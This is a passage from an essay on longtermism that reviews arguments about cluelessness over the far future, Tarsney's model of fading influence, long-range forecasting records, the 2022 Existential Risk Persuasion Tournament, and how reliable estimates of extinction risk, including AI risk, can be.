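Neither has a defined value, so nobody can say which is larger. Being almost certain that the physics is wrong does not help, because even with a 0.1% chance that it is right, the expected value of the gift is 0.999m + 0.001(∞ − ∞), which is still undefined.

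Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare infinite outcomes. Schwitzgebel doubts that any of them covers this case, though he accepts that a future one might. The simplest response is to ignore everything after the heat death of the universe, on the grounds that nobody knows anything about it. He calls this reasonable, but points out that longtermists would then be discounting distant times, which they otherwise refuse to do. He adds that if ignorance justifies this cutoff, it may justify an earlier one.

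Longtermists lose little in practice by accepting the cutoff, since almost all the lives they count come before the last stars burn out. Anyone else who tries to add up all the consequences of an act also faces this problem, even when choosing between charity and arson. So the argument gives everyone a reason to stop counting somewhere, but the case for stopping before a billion years has to come from what people can know about that period.

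### A war that might save humanity

Schwitzgebel next argues that people are clueless about the far future, meaning that they have no justified view on whether an act's effects over a billion years would be good or bad on balance. He had already suggested in *Against Longtermism* that a nuclear war might frighten humanity into caution, and he now adds numbers to that scenario.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is 2% per century. The chance of surviving 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, is

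0.98^100 = 13.3%

Now suppose that a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but that the survivors are so shaken that the risk falls to 1.9% per century for the whole 10,000 years. The chance becomes

0.95 × 0.981^100 = 14.0%

The war has made humanity slightly more likely to survive. Fighting it soon might even be best, because weapons may become more destructive, and in a hundred years the chance of surviving such a war might be only 75%.

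Schwitzgebel is showing how easy it is to invent a story about the distant future and attach numbers to it, not recommending war. He thinks people choose among such stories according to what pleases them. The result in his story depends heavily on the numbers. If the war had a 10% chance of killing everyone, rather than 5%, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 13.2%, slightly lower than without a war. Even at 5%, the survivors' extra caution would have to last about 5,000 years before the war improved the odds at all. People seem unlikely to remember one war so well for so long, but longtermists who hope that studying existential risk today will keep humanity careful for thousands of years are making a similar bet.

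### The dolphins' billion years

Most people who worry about extinction take it for granted that the world will be better in the very long run if humans survive. Schwitzgebel challenges this with an argument about dolphins, whose lives he thinks are plainly worth living. Suppose that humanity is almost bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years and will badly damage the planet when it does. Let a year with people and other thriving species be worth X, a year with the other species but no people X/100, and a year on the damaged planet X/200. Over a billion years, the totals are

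- 10^4 × X + 10^9 × X/200, or about 5 million X, if people stay and eventually destroy themselves;
- 10^9 × X/100, or 10 million X, if people peacefully stop having children now.

People contribute 99% of the value in any year they share with other species, but the other species last so much longer that peaceful human extinction comes out twice as good.

If people survived the whole billion years, the total would be a billion X, so about a 0.5% chance of lasting that long would be enough to make staying the better choice. Schwitzgebel expects this reply and answers that if humans left, dolphins or bonobos might have intelligent descendants who cared more for play and love than for technology and conquest. He asks whether humans are more likely than such a species to last a billion years, and suspects that "we flatter ourselves" if we think so.

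Schwitzgebel's figures support less than they seem to, because they favour a peaceful exit, which almost nobody is planning. A war that killed everyone today and ruined the planet would leave a total of 5 million X, slightly less than the 5.01 million X if the same disaster happened in 10,000 years. So even on his numbers, people should try to prevent that war. A disease that killed only humans is a harder case, since it would leave the dolphins unharmed. Schwitzgebel also concedes that if people could obliterate the whole planet, it would be reasonable to expect that doing so would make the next billion years much worse.

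The argument has little effect on people who value human art and science for their own sake, as one of Parfit's two groups did. It is aimed at people who claim to weigh the good of the universe impartially but still assume that the result will favour their own species.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Ignorance alone isn't enough for Schwitzgebel's conclusion. If preventing extinction had a 50.1% chance of doing good over a billion years and a 49.9% chance of doing equal harm, a longtermist could multiply that small difference by trillions of lives. He therefore suggests treating the good and bad long-run effects of a war as exactly equally likely. Alternatively, people might assume that its total effect over a billion years equals its effect in the short to medium term, unless they have good enough evidence to the contrary. Lastly, he suggests that decision theory doesn't work for such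 questions. He compares himself to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who set equally plausible arguments against each other until people suspended judgment.

Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* draws a distinction that helps to choose among these suggestions. Someone who leaves home by the back door rather than the front may delay a passer-by, change which strangers meet and have children, and so cause the birth of a tyrant or a great doctor centuries later. But there is no reason to think one door is more likely than the other to lead to either outcome. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and here it seems reasonable to treat the good and bad possibilities as equally likely and ignore them.

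Complex cluelessness arises when people have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Donating to a charity that saves children from malaria may make a country richer and better governed, or it may raise its population and strain its resources, and either effect could last for generations. Being unsure how to weigh these effects is different from judging them equal. If the long-run effects of giving and not giving were exactly equal in value, and the charity could then save one extra child at no extra cost, giving would be better. But someone who is unsure how to weigh centuries of growth against centuries of scarcity would still be unsure whether giving is better, even with the extra child saved.

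The nuclear story is a case of complex cluelessness. War might teach caution, but it might also destroy the institutions that keep people safe. An exact 50% chance is a poor description of this uncertainty because it implies that the reasons balance perfectly. Schwitzgebel's suggestion that decision theory fails here is more convincing. One way to develop it is to say that a careful person should hold a range of probabilities, perhaps from 40% to 60%, that an act will do good in the long run. When these probabilities are multiplied by trillions of lives, the act comes out as right at one end of the range and wrong at the other.

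This problem also affects people who aren't longtermists. Bednets have long-run effects too, so a donor who must weigh every consequence is as clueless about whether to fund preventing malaria as about whether to fund deflecting asteroids. Schwitzgebel avoids the problem by leaving the very distant future out of every decision. Longtermists reply that people do understand the distant effects of at least one kind of act.

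### What extinction lets people predict

Greaves and MacAskill rely on the example of extinction, the clearest of their persistent states. Predicting that an extinct species will still be absent in a given century doesn't require forecasting anything else about that century. For example, we know that there are no dodos today because of people who came to Mauritius in the seventeenth century, even though we don't know how dodos would be living now if they had survived.

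People can predict one very long-lasting effect of a present disaster. But they still have to show that survival would be better, contrary to the dolphin argument, and that humanity would last long enough for the difference to matter. Schwitzgebel's third argument is that even if we could guess correctly which acts help, their expected benefit after a billion years would be negligible.

He compares a donation with a vote. In an election with ten million voters, one vote has roughly a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the result. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a $100,000 gift leads to a trillion extra good lives after a billion years is only 100,000 times smaller. He thinks this estimate is far too high, given how many other people, with plans of their own, will live between the donor and the result. If success required twelve events, each with a one-in-ten chance, its odds would already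 be one in a trillion, and it would surely require many more than twelve.

If a gift's effects had a 50% chance of ending in each century, the chance that they would last a billion years would have more than three million zeros after the decimal point. That rate may be realistic for a new law or school, which later people can abolish or would have founded anyway, but it is less realistic for preventing extinction. If a gift prevents human extinction this century, people born later cannot make it redundant, because without it they would not have been born. Its effect ends only if humanity dies out for some other reason, or if another species would eventually have taken humanity's place.

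Schwitzgebel also tries more generous numbers. He grants a 1% chance that surviving the next 10,000 years would nearly eliminate existential risk and lock in good values, leaving only a 1% chance per million years that something undoes the result. The chance of its lasting a billion years is then

0.01 × 0.99^1,000 = 1 in 2.3 million

and this multiplies whatever small chance the gift had of preventing extinction in the first place.

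As with his earlier figure of 1% per century, a small chance that the danger is much lower changes the answer greatly. Giving a 1-in-1,000 chance to a danger of 1% per *billion* years instead makes the overall figure more than twenty times as high.

Schwitzgebel would not use such distant effects even to choose between otherwise equal options. If the expected benefit is a quadrillionth of a life, it is not worth even a millisecond of thought. He also fears that the habit of weighing such effects encourages authoritarian fantasies and self-serving excuses, and that it adds errors to decisions people could otherwise make well.

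### How quickly influence fades

Tarsney (2023), in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, asked how fast a present effect can fade before it stops mattering. He compared two ways to spend $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, it buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he uses as his unit of value. Spent on reducing existential risk, its value in the far future is

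p × ∫ (a + b × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the value of every year t, counted from a thousand years after now until the last stars burn out. The symbols mean the following:

- p is how much the money raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years;
- a is what civilization on Earth is worth per year;
- b is what a settled star is worth per year;
- n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by year t;
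- r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference the money made.

A cancelling event could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilization the money helped to save. It could also be the replacement of a civilization the money failed to save, after another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere. After either event, it no longer matters whether the donor acted. The chance that no such event has happened by year t is e^(−rt).

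Tarsney estimates p, the amount by which spending a million dollars raises the chance of human survival, by supposing that if everyone worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, they could raise that chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14, or 1 in 50 trillion. He thinks this is much too low, but he chose it to make the test hard for longtermism. He also assumes that people start settling other stars in a thousand years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and support an average of 300 million people around each star.

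While settlers are spreading through the Milky Way, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. If r is the rate of cancelling events, the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all later times is 6/r⁴, so the money is about 10,000 times more valuable if those events are ten times rarer. The table gives some of Tarsney's results.

| One cancelling event per | Value of $1 million spent on existential risk (public health = 1) | Time by which 99% of the value has arrived |
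|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000001 | 540 years |
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 10,000 years |
| 7,400 years | 1 | 74,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 100 million years | 450 billion | 1 billion years |

The two ways of spending the money are equally good if cancelling events happen about once every 7,400 years, a risk of 1.3% per century. At a constant 1% per century, the figure Schwitzgebel suggested in *Against Longtermism*, spending it on reducing existential risk is only about three times as good, but most readers would have expected it to be worse.

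The advantage of reducing existential risk over public health depends on space settlement. If people never leave the Earth, only the term a remains, which Tarsney sets at 600,000 units a year. Reducing existential risk then does better only if cancelling events happen less than once in about 80 million years. Few people would be confident that such events are that rare on a single planet with many inventive people.

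Tarsney and Schwitzgebel disagree less than they seem to, as the last column shows. If cancelling events happen once every 100,000 years, nearly all the value arrives within about a million years, so someone can favour work on existential risk and still ignore everything after a billion years.

No one knows the true rate of cancelling events, and Tarsney cannot exclude even extremely low ones. This uncertainty helps longtermism, because reducing existential risk would do far more good if the rate were low. A donor who thinks there is a 1-in-47-million chance that cancelling events come once in a million years should give to reducing existential risk, even if the money would do no good at any other rate. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such tiny chances of enormous benefits decide everything. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust to people who accept fanaticism,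 but that for everyone else it may depend on plausible but far from obvious claims about the future.

His model assumes that survival is better than extinction and that the donor's money helps. It is therefore a good reply to the claim that distant effects are always negligible, but not to someone who is clueless about whether those effects are good. It also doesn't address the dolphin example. In the model, another intelligent species that replaced humanity would be an equally good substitute, but Schwitzgebel suggested that it might be better.

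### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Tarsney thinks that if people cannot improve the far future, the reason is ignorance rather than lack of power. Someone who knew the chances of every consequence of every act could write a book of exact instructions for key people, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that part of this knowledge is impossible to obtain, even in principle. Vaden Masrani uses Popper's argument against longtermism in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*.

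Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will learn, since anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, and there can be no science of history that resembles physics. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws or patterns that let people predict it. As a young man he had accepted for a time the Marxist claim that socialism was inevitable and that everyone therefore had a duty to help bring it about. Masrani thinks longtermists make the same mistake. He argues that people who believe they know where history is going have an excuse for ignoring those who suffer now.

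The comparison is only partly fair. Marxists claimed that socialism was bound to come, whereas Ord gives humanity a five-in-six chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and wants people to act because the outcome isn't settled. Popper's argument against prophecy doesn't obviously rule out estimating probabilities. A mathematician can't write out a proof that won't be found until next year, but she may have a sensible opinion about whether it will be found. Popper also said that his argument allowed predictions of what would happen under certain conditions. "If humans die out, they will make no more discoveries" is a prediction of this kind, and no future discovery can prove it wrong.

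Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that scientists forecast the climate of 2100, and that forecasting the dangers of AI differs only in degree. Masrani replied that climate forecasts use physical laws, which hold at all times and places, while forecasts about AI extend trends, and trends stop. For example, a child who grows one foot in its first year and two in its second does not keep growing at that rate.

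He is right about trends, but his division is less clear than it looks, because the climate in 2100 also depends on how much fuel people burn, which depends on what they choose and invent. Physicists can still calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Similarly, biologists can study how a disease with given properties would spread without knowing whether anyone will make it.

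Popper's point applies as soon as new knowledge starts to matter, which may be within a few years, so it is no more a problem for longtermists than for a government planning schools or power stations. If we cannot predict what people will learn, we also cannot be sure that they will not learn how to kill everyone. The point is strongest against confident claims about what happens after the present dangers, such as the claim that risk will fall to a low level and stay there, or any firm figure for Tarsney's r.

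### The record of long-range forecasts

Direct evidence about forecasting covers much shorter periods. Schwitzgebel writes that the accuracy of even expert forecasts of politics and economics tends to decline towards chance within five to ten years. He cites earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and points readers to a chapter by Bernard and Vivalt in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Tarsney notes that accuracy in Tetlock's data stayed well above chance, though it did decline.

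The longest careful test comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last outcomes became known in 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. The researchers compared experts, meaning people who had worked on the subject professionally, with well-educated people from other fields.

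The main measure was the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
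| Average score on borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Nuclear forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Border forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

Experts on nuclear weapons forecast clearly better than the others. Over 10 and 25 years they also easily beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, which is hard to do when change is rare. Their average score worsened only from 0.02 at 5 years to 0.05 at 25. Experts on borders had no advantage, and errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast. When Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves beyond their data, border forecasts became no better than answering 50% to every question soon after 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts were still better than that after 100.

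These results refute the claim that nobody can foresee anything in politics 25 years ahead, but they only weakly support stronger claims. Tetlock had chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and the researchers admit that the questions were easy and the period calm. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and because they had to answer in steps of 10%, nearly two-thirds of their answers were zero.

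Most of the forecasters also underestimated how risk builds up over time. Those who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years usually raised that figure too little for longer periods, though the nuclear experts came closest to the correct arithmetic.

A good record on ordinary questions may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting disasters. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, against 18% from the others. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, because they had rated the risk lower. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same chance, 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record doesn't help anyone choose between them.

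Older forecasts add little to this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many past long-range forecasts were too imprecise to judge, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead. Nearly all this research is also about predicting events, which is easier than predicting what difference an act will make. One of the forecasters in 1997 wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The forecast was accurate, but it gave no indication of whether those weapons would leave humanity more or less careful in a thousand years.

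## Whether the probability of extinction can be estimated

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is his own judgment of the evidence, not the result of a calculation. In *The Precipice* he estimates the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He puts AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural dangers together at 1 in 10,000. He adds 1 in 30 for human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen.

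The evidence behind these figures varies a great deal. Ord's figure for natural dangers is close to the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the long survival of the genus *Homo*, but natural dangers make up less than a thousandth of his total. AI makes up more than half. For AI, he started from what he took to be the general view of experts, that machines have about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His overall AI risk of 1 in 10 then implies that such machines would have roughly a 1-in-5 chance of depriving humanity of its future, and nobody has measured a probability of this kind.

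Ord says that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means anything from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. The estimates cover permanent collapse and a "world in chains" as well as extinction. They also allow for the efforts people will probably make to protect themselves, so 1 in 6 is not his estimate of the risk if nobody acted.

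### Guessing without precedents

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI when making AI policy. They don't object to academics or companies making these forecasts. But they think a government that limits what people may do, for example by stopping companies from publishing their AI models, owes those people an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one.

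Most estimates of risk are based on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

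A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The danger from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable theory. Extrapolating from smaller disasters wouldn't help either, as the blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. AI has killed too few people to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

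The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster can have a good record while enormously exaggerating rare risks. For example, two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. When that event doesn't happen, her 1% forecast adds only 0.0001 to her Brier score, while a 90% forecast that comes true adds 0.01. Luck on ordinary questions therefore affects the two forecasters' scores far more than her exaggeration does. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

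This result makes it very hard to show that a forecaster has exaggerated the risk of extinction, but it is not evidence that anyone has. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect exaggeration because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of AI experts (2025), suggests a bias in the other direction, since the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. Ignorance may have made them complacent, or worried people may read more about the subject.

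Governments also can't always wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the dispute about AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting, just as leaving AI alone is a choice. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can check who was right. That is a good reason to use probabilities for AI's progress over the next few years, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody will be able to check the forecast.

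Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the original essay asked how they could know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk if nobody can estimate it. Their other recommendation, that governments choose policies worth having even if the risk turns out to be negligible, fits their argument better.

### A base rate of zero

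The base rate of human extinction, meaning how often it has happened so far, is zero. Some sceptics regard this as the one solid number in the debate, but it proves very little, just as the fact that a person has never died does not show that they are immortal.

The rate of zero also depends on the choice of reference class. If the class includes every species that has ever lived, not just humans, the extinction rate is close to one. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to borrowed reference classes also applies to classes that suggest a low risk. Even if the class is limited to humans, a record without extinction does not justify a probability of zero, and Laplace's rule never gives zero, however long the record. For weapons and machines that have existed for only a few decades, or don't exist yet, the record is far too short to be reassuring.

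Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also had to correct for a bias that philosophers call observer selection. Nobody could record a base rate other than zero for the extinction of their own species. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how this bias affected the argument that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without disaster. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions had destroyed most planets, astronomers on the remaining ones would all find that their own planet had survived, just as they would if the collisions were harmless. So we can't determine from the Earth's survival alone whether such collisions are safe.

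Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If collisions often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, when there had been less time for a destructive collision, but the Earth formed comparatively late. From this and earlier work on accelerators, they concluded that the risk from these machines was below one in a trillion per year.

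Observer selection weakens some evidence, but people can still study events that leave witnesses. Astronomers on Earth might see a collision destroy a distant star. A nuclear war that killed a million people would leave historians to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is evidence about how often they occur. It is much weaker evidence about how many of them would grow into something worse.

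### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to estimate the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts came mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks, but they were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

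*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers later merged expert teams with superforecaster teams so that each side could try to persuade the other. Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030 and for persuasive written arguments. Because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asked whether the incentives were bad, though it noted that most of the money was for other things.

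For the distant questions, the organisers relied on reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) discuss in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Each forecaster also predicts the other forecasters' answers, and earns more for predicting them well. The hope is that when everyone else is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to try to find it too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works when there is little evidence. Forecasters in a future tournament could do well by copying the published answers from the first one.

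*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, reported the main results of the forecasting tournament. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In a post written with the Institute, Rose Hadshar compared the superforecasters' estimates for particular dangers with Ord's. Ord's should be somewhat higher because they are for any existential catastrophe by 2120, while the tournament's estimates are for extinction by 2100. For the tournament's AI question, extinction included a fall to fewer than 5,000 people.

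| Danger | Median superforecaster | Median expert | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 17% |

The experts were more worried than Ord about nuclear war and less worried about AI. Ord's estimate for engineered pathogens, 3.3%, was 330 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. He thought engineered pathogens were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely to cause extinction as engineered pathogens. The participants had not debated the question about engineered pathogens, which was asked in a survey after the tournament because the organisers' funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas. Still, a disagreement about which danger is greater matters more for practical decisions than a disagreement about the total risk.

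Experts and superforecasters disagreed about how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, as well as about when it would arrive. A later survey asked both groups to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or would transform the economy just as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, six times the superforecasters' new estimate.

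Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were updating on evidence as Bayesians should, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear of soon being proved wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

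The tournament also had practical problems. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another thought slow written comments were the wrong way to discuss such complicated questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. So the tournament is weak evidence that the two sides could never agree.

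The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of the AI experts on this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole, but that fifth contained only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts together, so this may show only that they know one another well.

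The second digit of 0.38% is not reliable. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the true risks could be higher or lower. The problem can be severe in surveys of the public. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys with the same wording, each of more than 200 people, in which the median answers were 1% and 0.00001%. The Institute's public survey produced estimates about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less easily swayed, but nobody had tested that in the tournament.

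### How the forecasters have done since

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
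|---|---|---|
| AI score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, which is a Bayes factor of 3.7 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the factors for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent. All four came from the same surge in AI, so the combined factor is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65.

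*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on such tests. The machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low. More recent forecasts have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right or fairly close on four tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measured hacking skills.

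Across all the tournament questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results do not show that the experts are probably right about extinction. Both groups expected too much progress in some areas. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

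The Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Even if the experts had been clearly more accurate, a forecast that machines will soon win mathematics medals covers only one step of an argument for extinction. The mathematics results do not test the other steps, which concern whether the machines would act against people, whether anyone would stop them, and whether some people would survive. Questions about 2030 will provide a longer record but have the same limitation.

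Faster progress does give people a reason to raise their estimate if it was low because they expected AI to develop slowly. The superforecasters' answers to the later survey suggest by how much. When asked to assume that the technology would arrive by 2070, they roughly quadrupled their estimate, to only 1%.

### When a reassuring calculation is wrong

Critics of alarming estimates often contrast them with proper scientific calculations that put a risk near zero. Ord and colleagues examined such calculations and found that their apparent precision can mislead too. Suppose a report gives a disaster a probability of one in a billion. That is its probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

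P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the report is right, weighted by the chance that it is right. The second is the risk if the report is wrong, weighted by the chance of that. If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a 1% chance of happening if it were, the total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = about 0.00001

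or 1 in 100,000. The risk is ten thousand times as high as the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted, mostly for honest errors, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. One safety argument for an American particle accelerator took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was at most 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

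The 1% is harder to defend. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 in their example, which gives an overall risk of just over one in a million. The result depends almost entirely on this number, and they admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider, a bigger accelerator near Geneva.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
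| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

To choose a row, a person has to estimate how likely the disaster would seem, given everything else she knows, if she had never seen the report. A known way for the disaster to happen would raise that probability, and a second, independent argument for safety would lower it. Nobody can think of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and Ord and colleagues note that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so.

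The kind of flaw matters too, because most mistakes in a risk estimate don't hide a serious danger. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, and it reached 15 million. They had left an important nuclear reaction out of their model. The fallout contributed to a fisherman's death, but the prediction was wrong by a factor of less than four. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was too low by a factor of more than a hundred because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. If a similar mistake made a one-in-a-billion risk estimate a hundred times too small, the true risk would be only one in ten million. For the true risk to be 1%, the estimate would have to be too small by a factor of ten million.

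The accelerator argument that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected had a flaw that no one noticed until the machine had been running for five years. When they repaired the argument, the upper limit on the risk came out lower than before, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider guarded better against error by giving several arguments. They argued that any black hole it made would almost certainly evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. They also calculated that, even if both of these arguments were wrong, black holes dangerous to the Earth would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments were independent and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were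 flawed would be one in a billion. The real chance is higher because these arguments share some physics, but a single mistake would not defeat them all.

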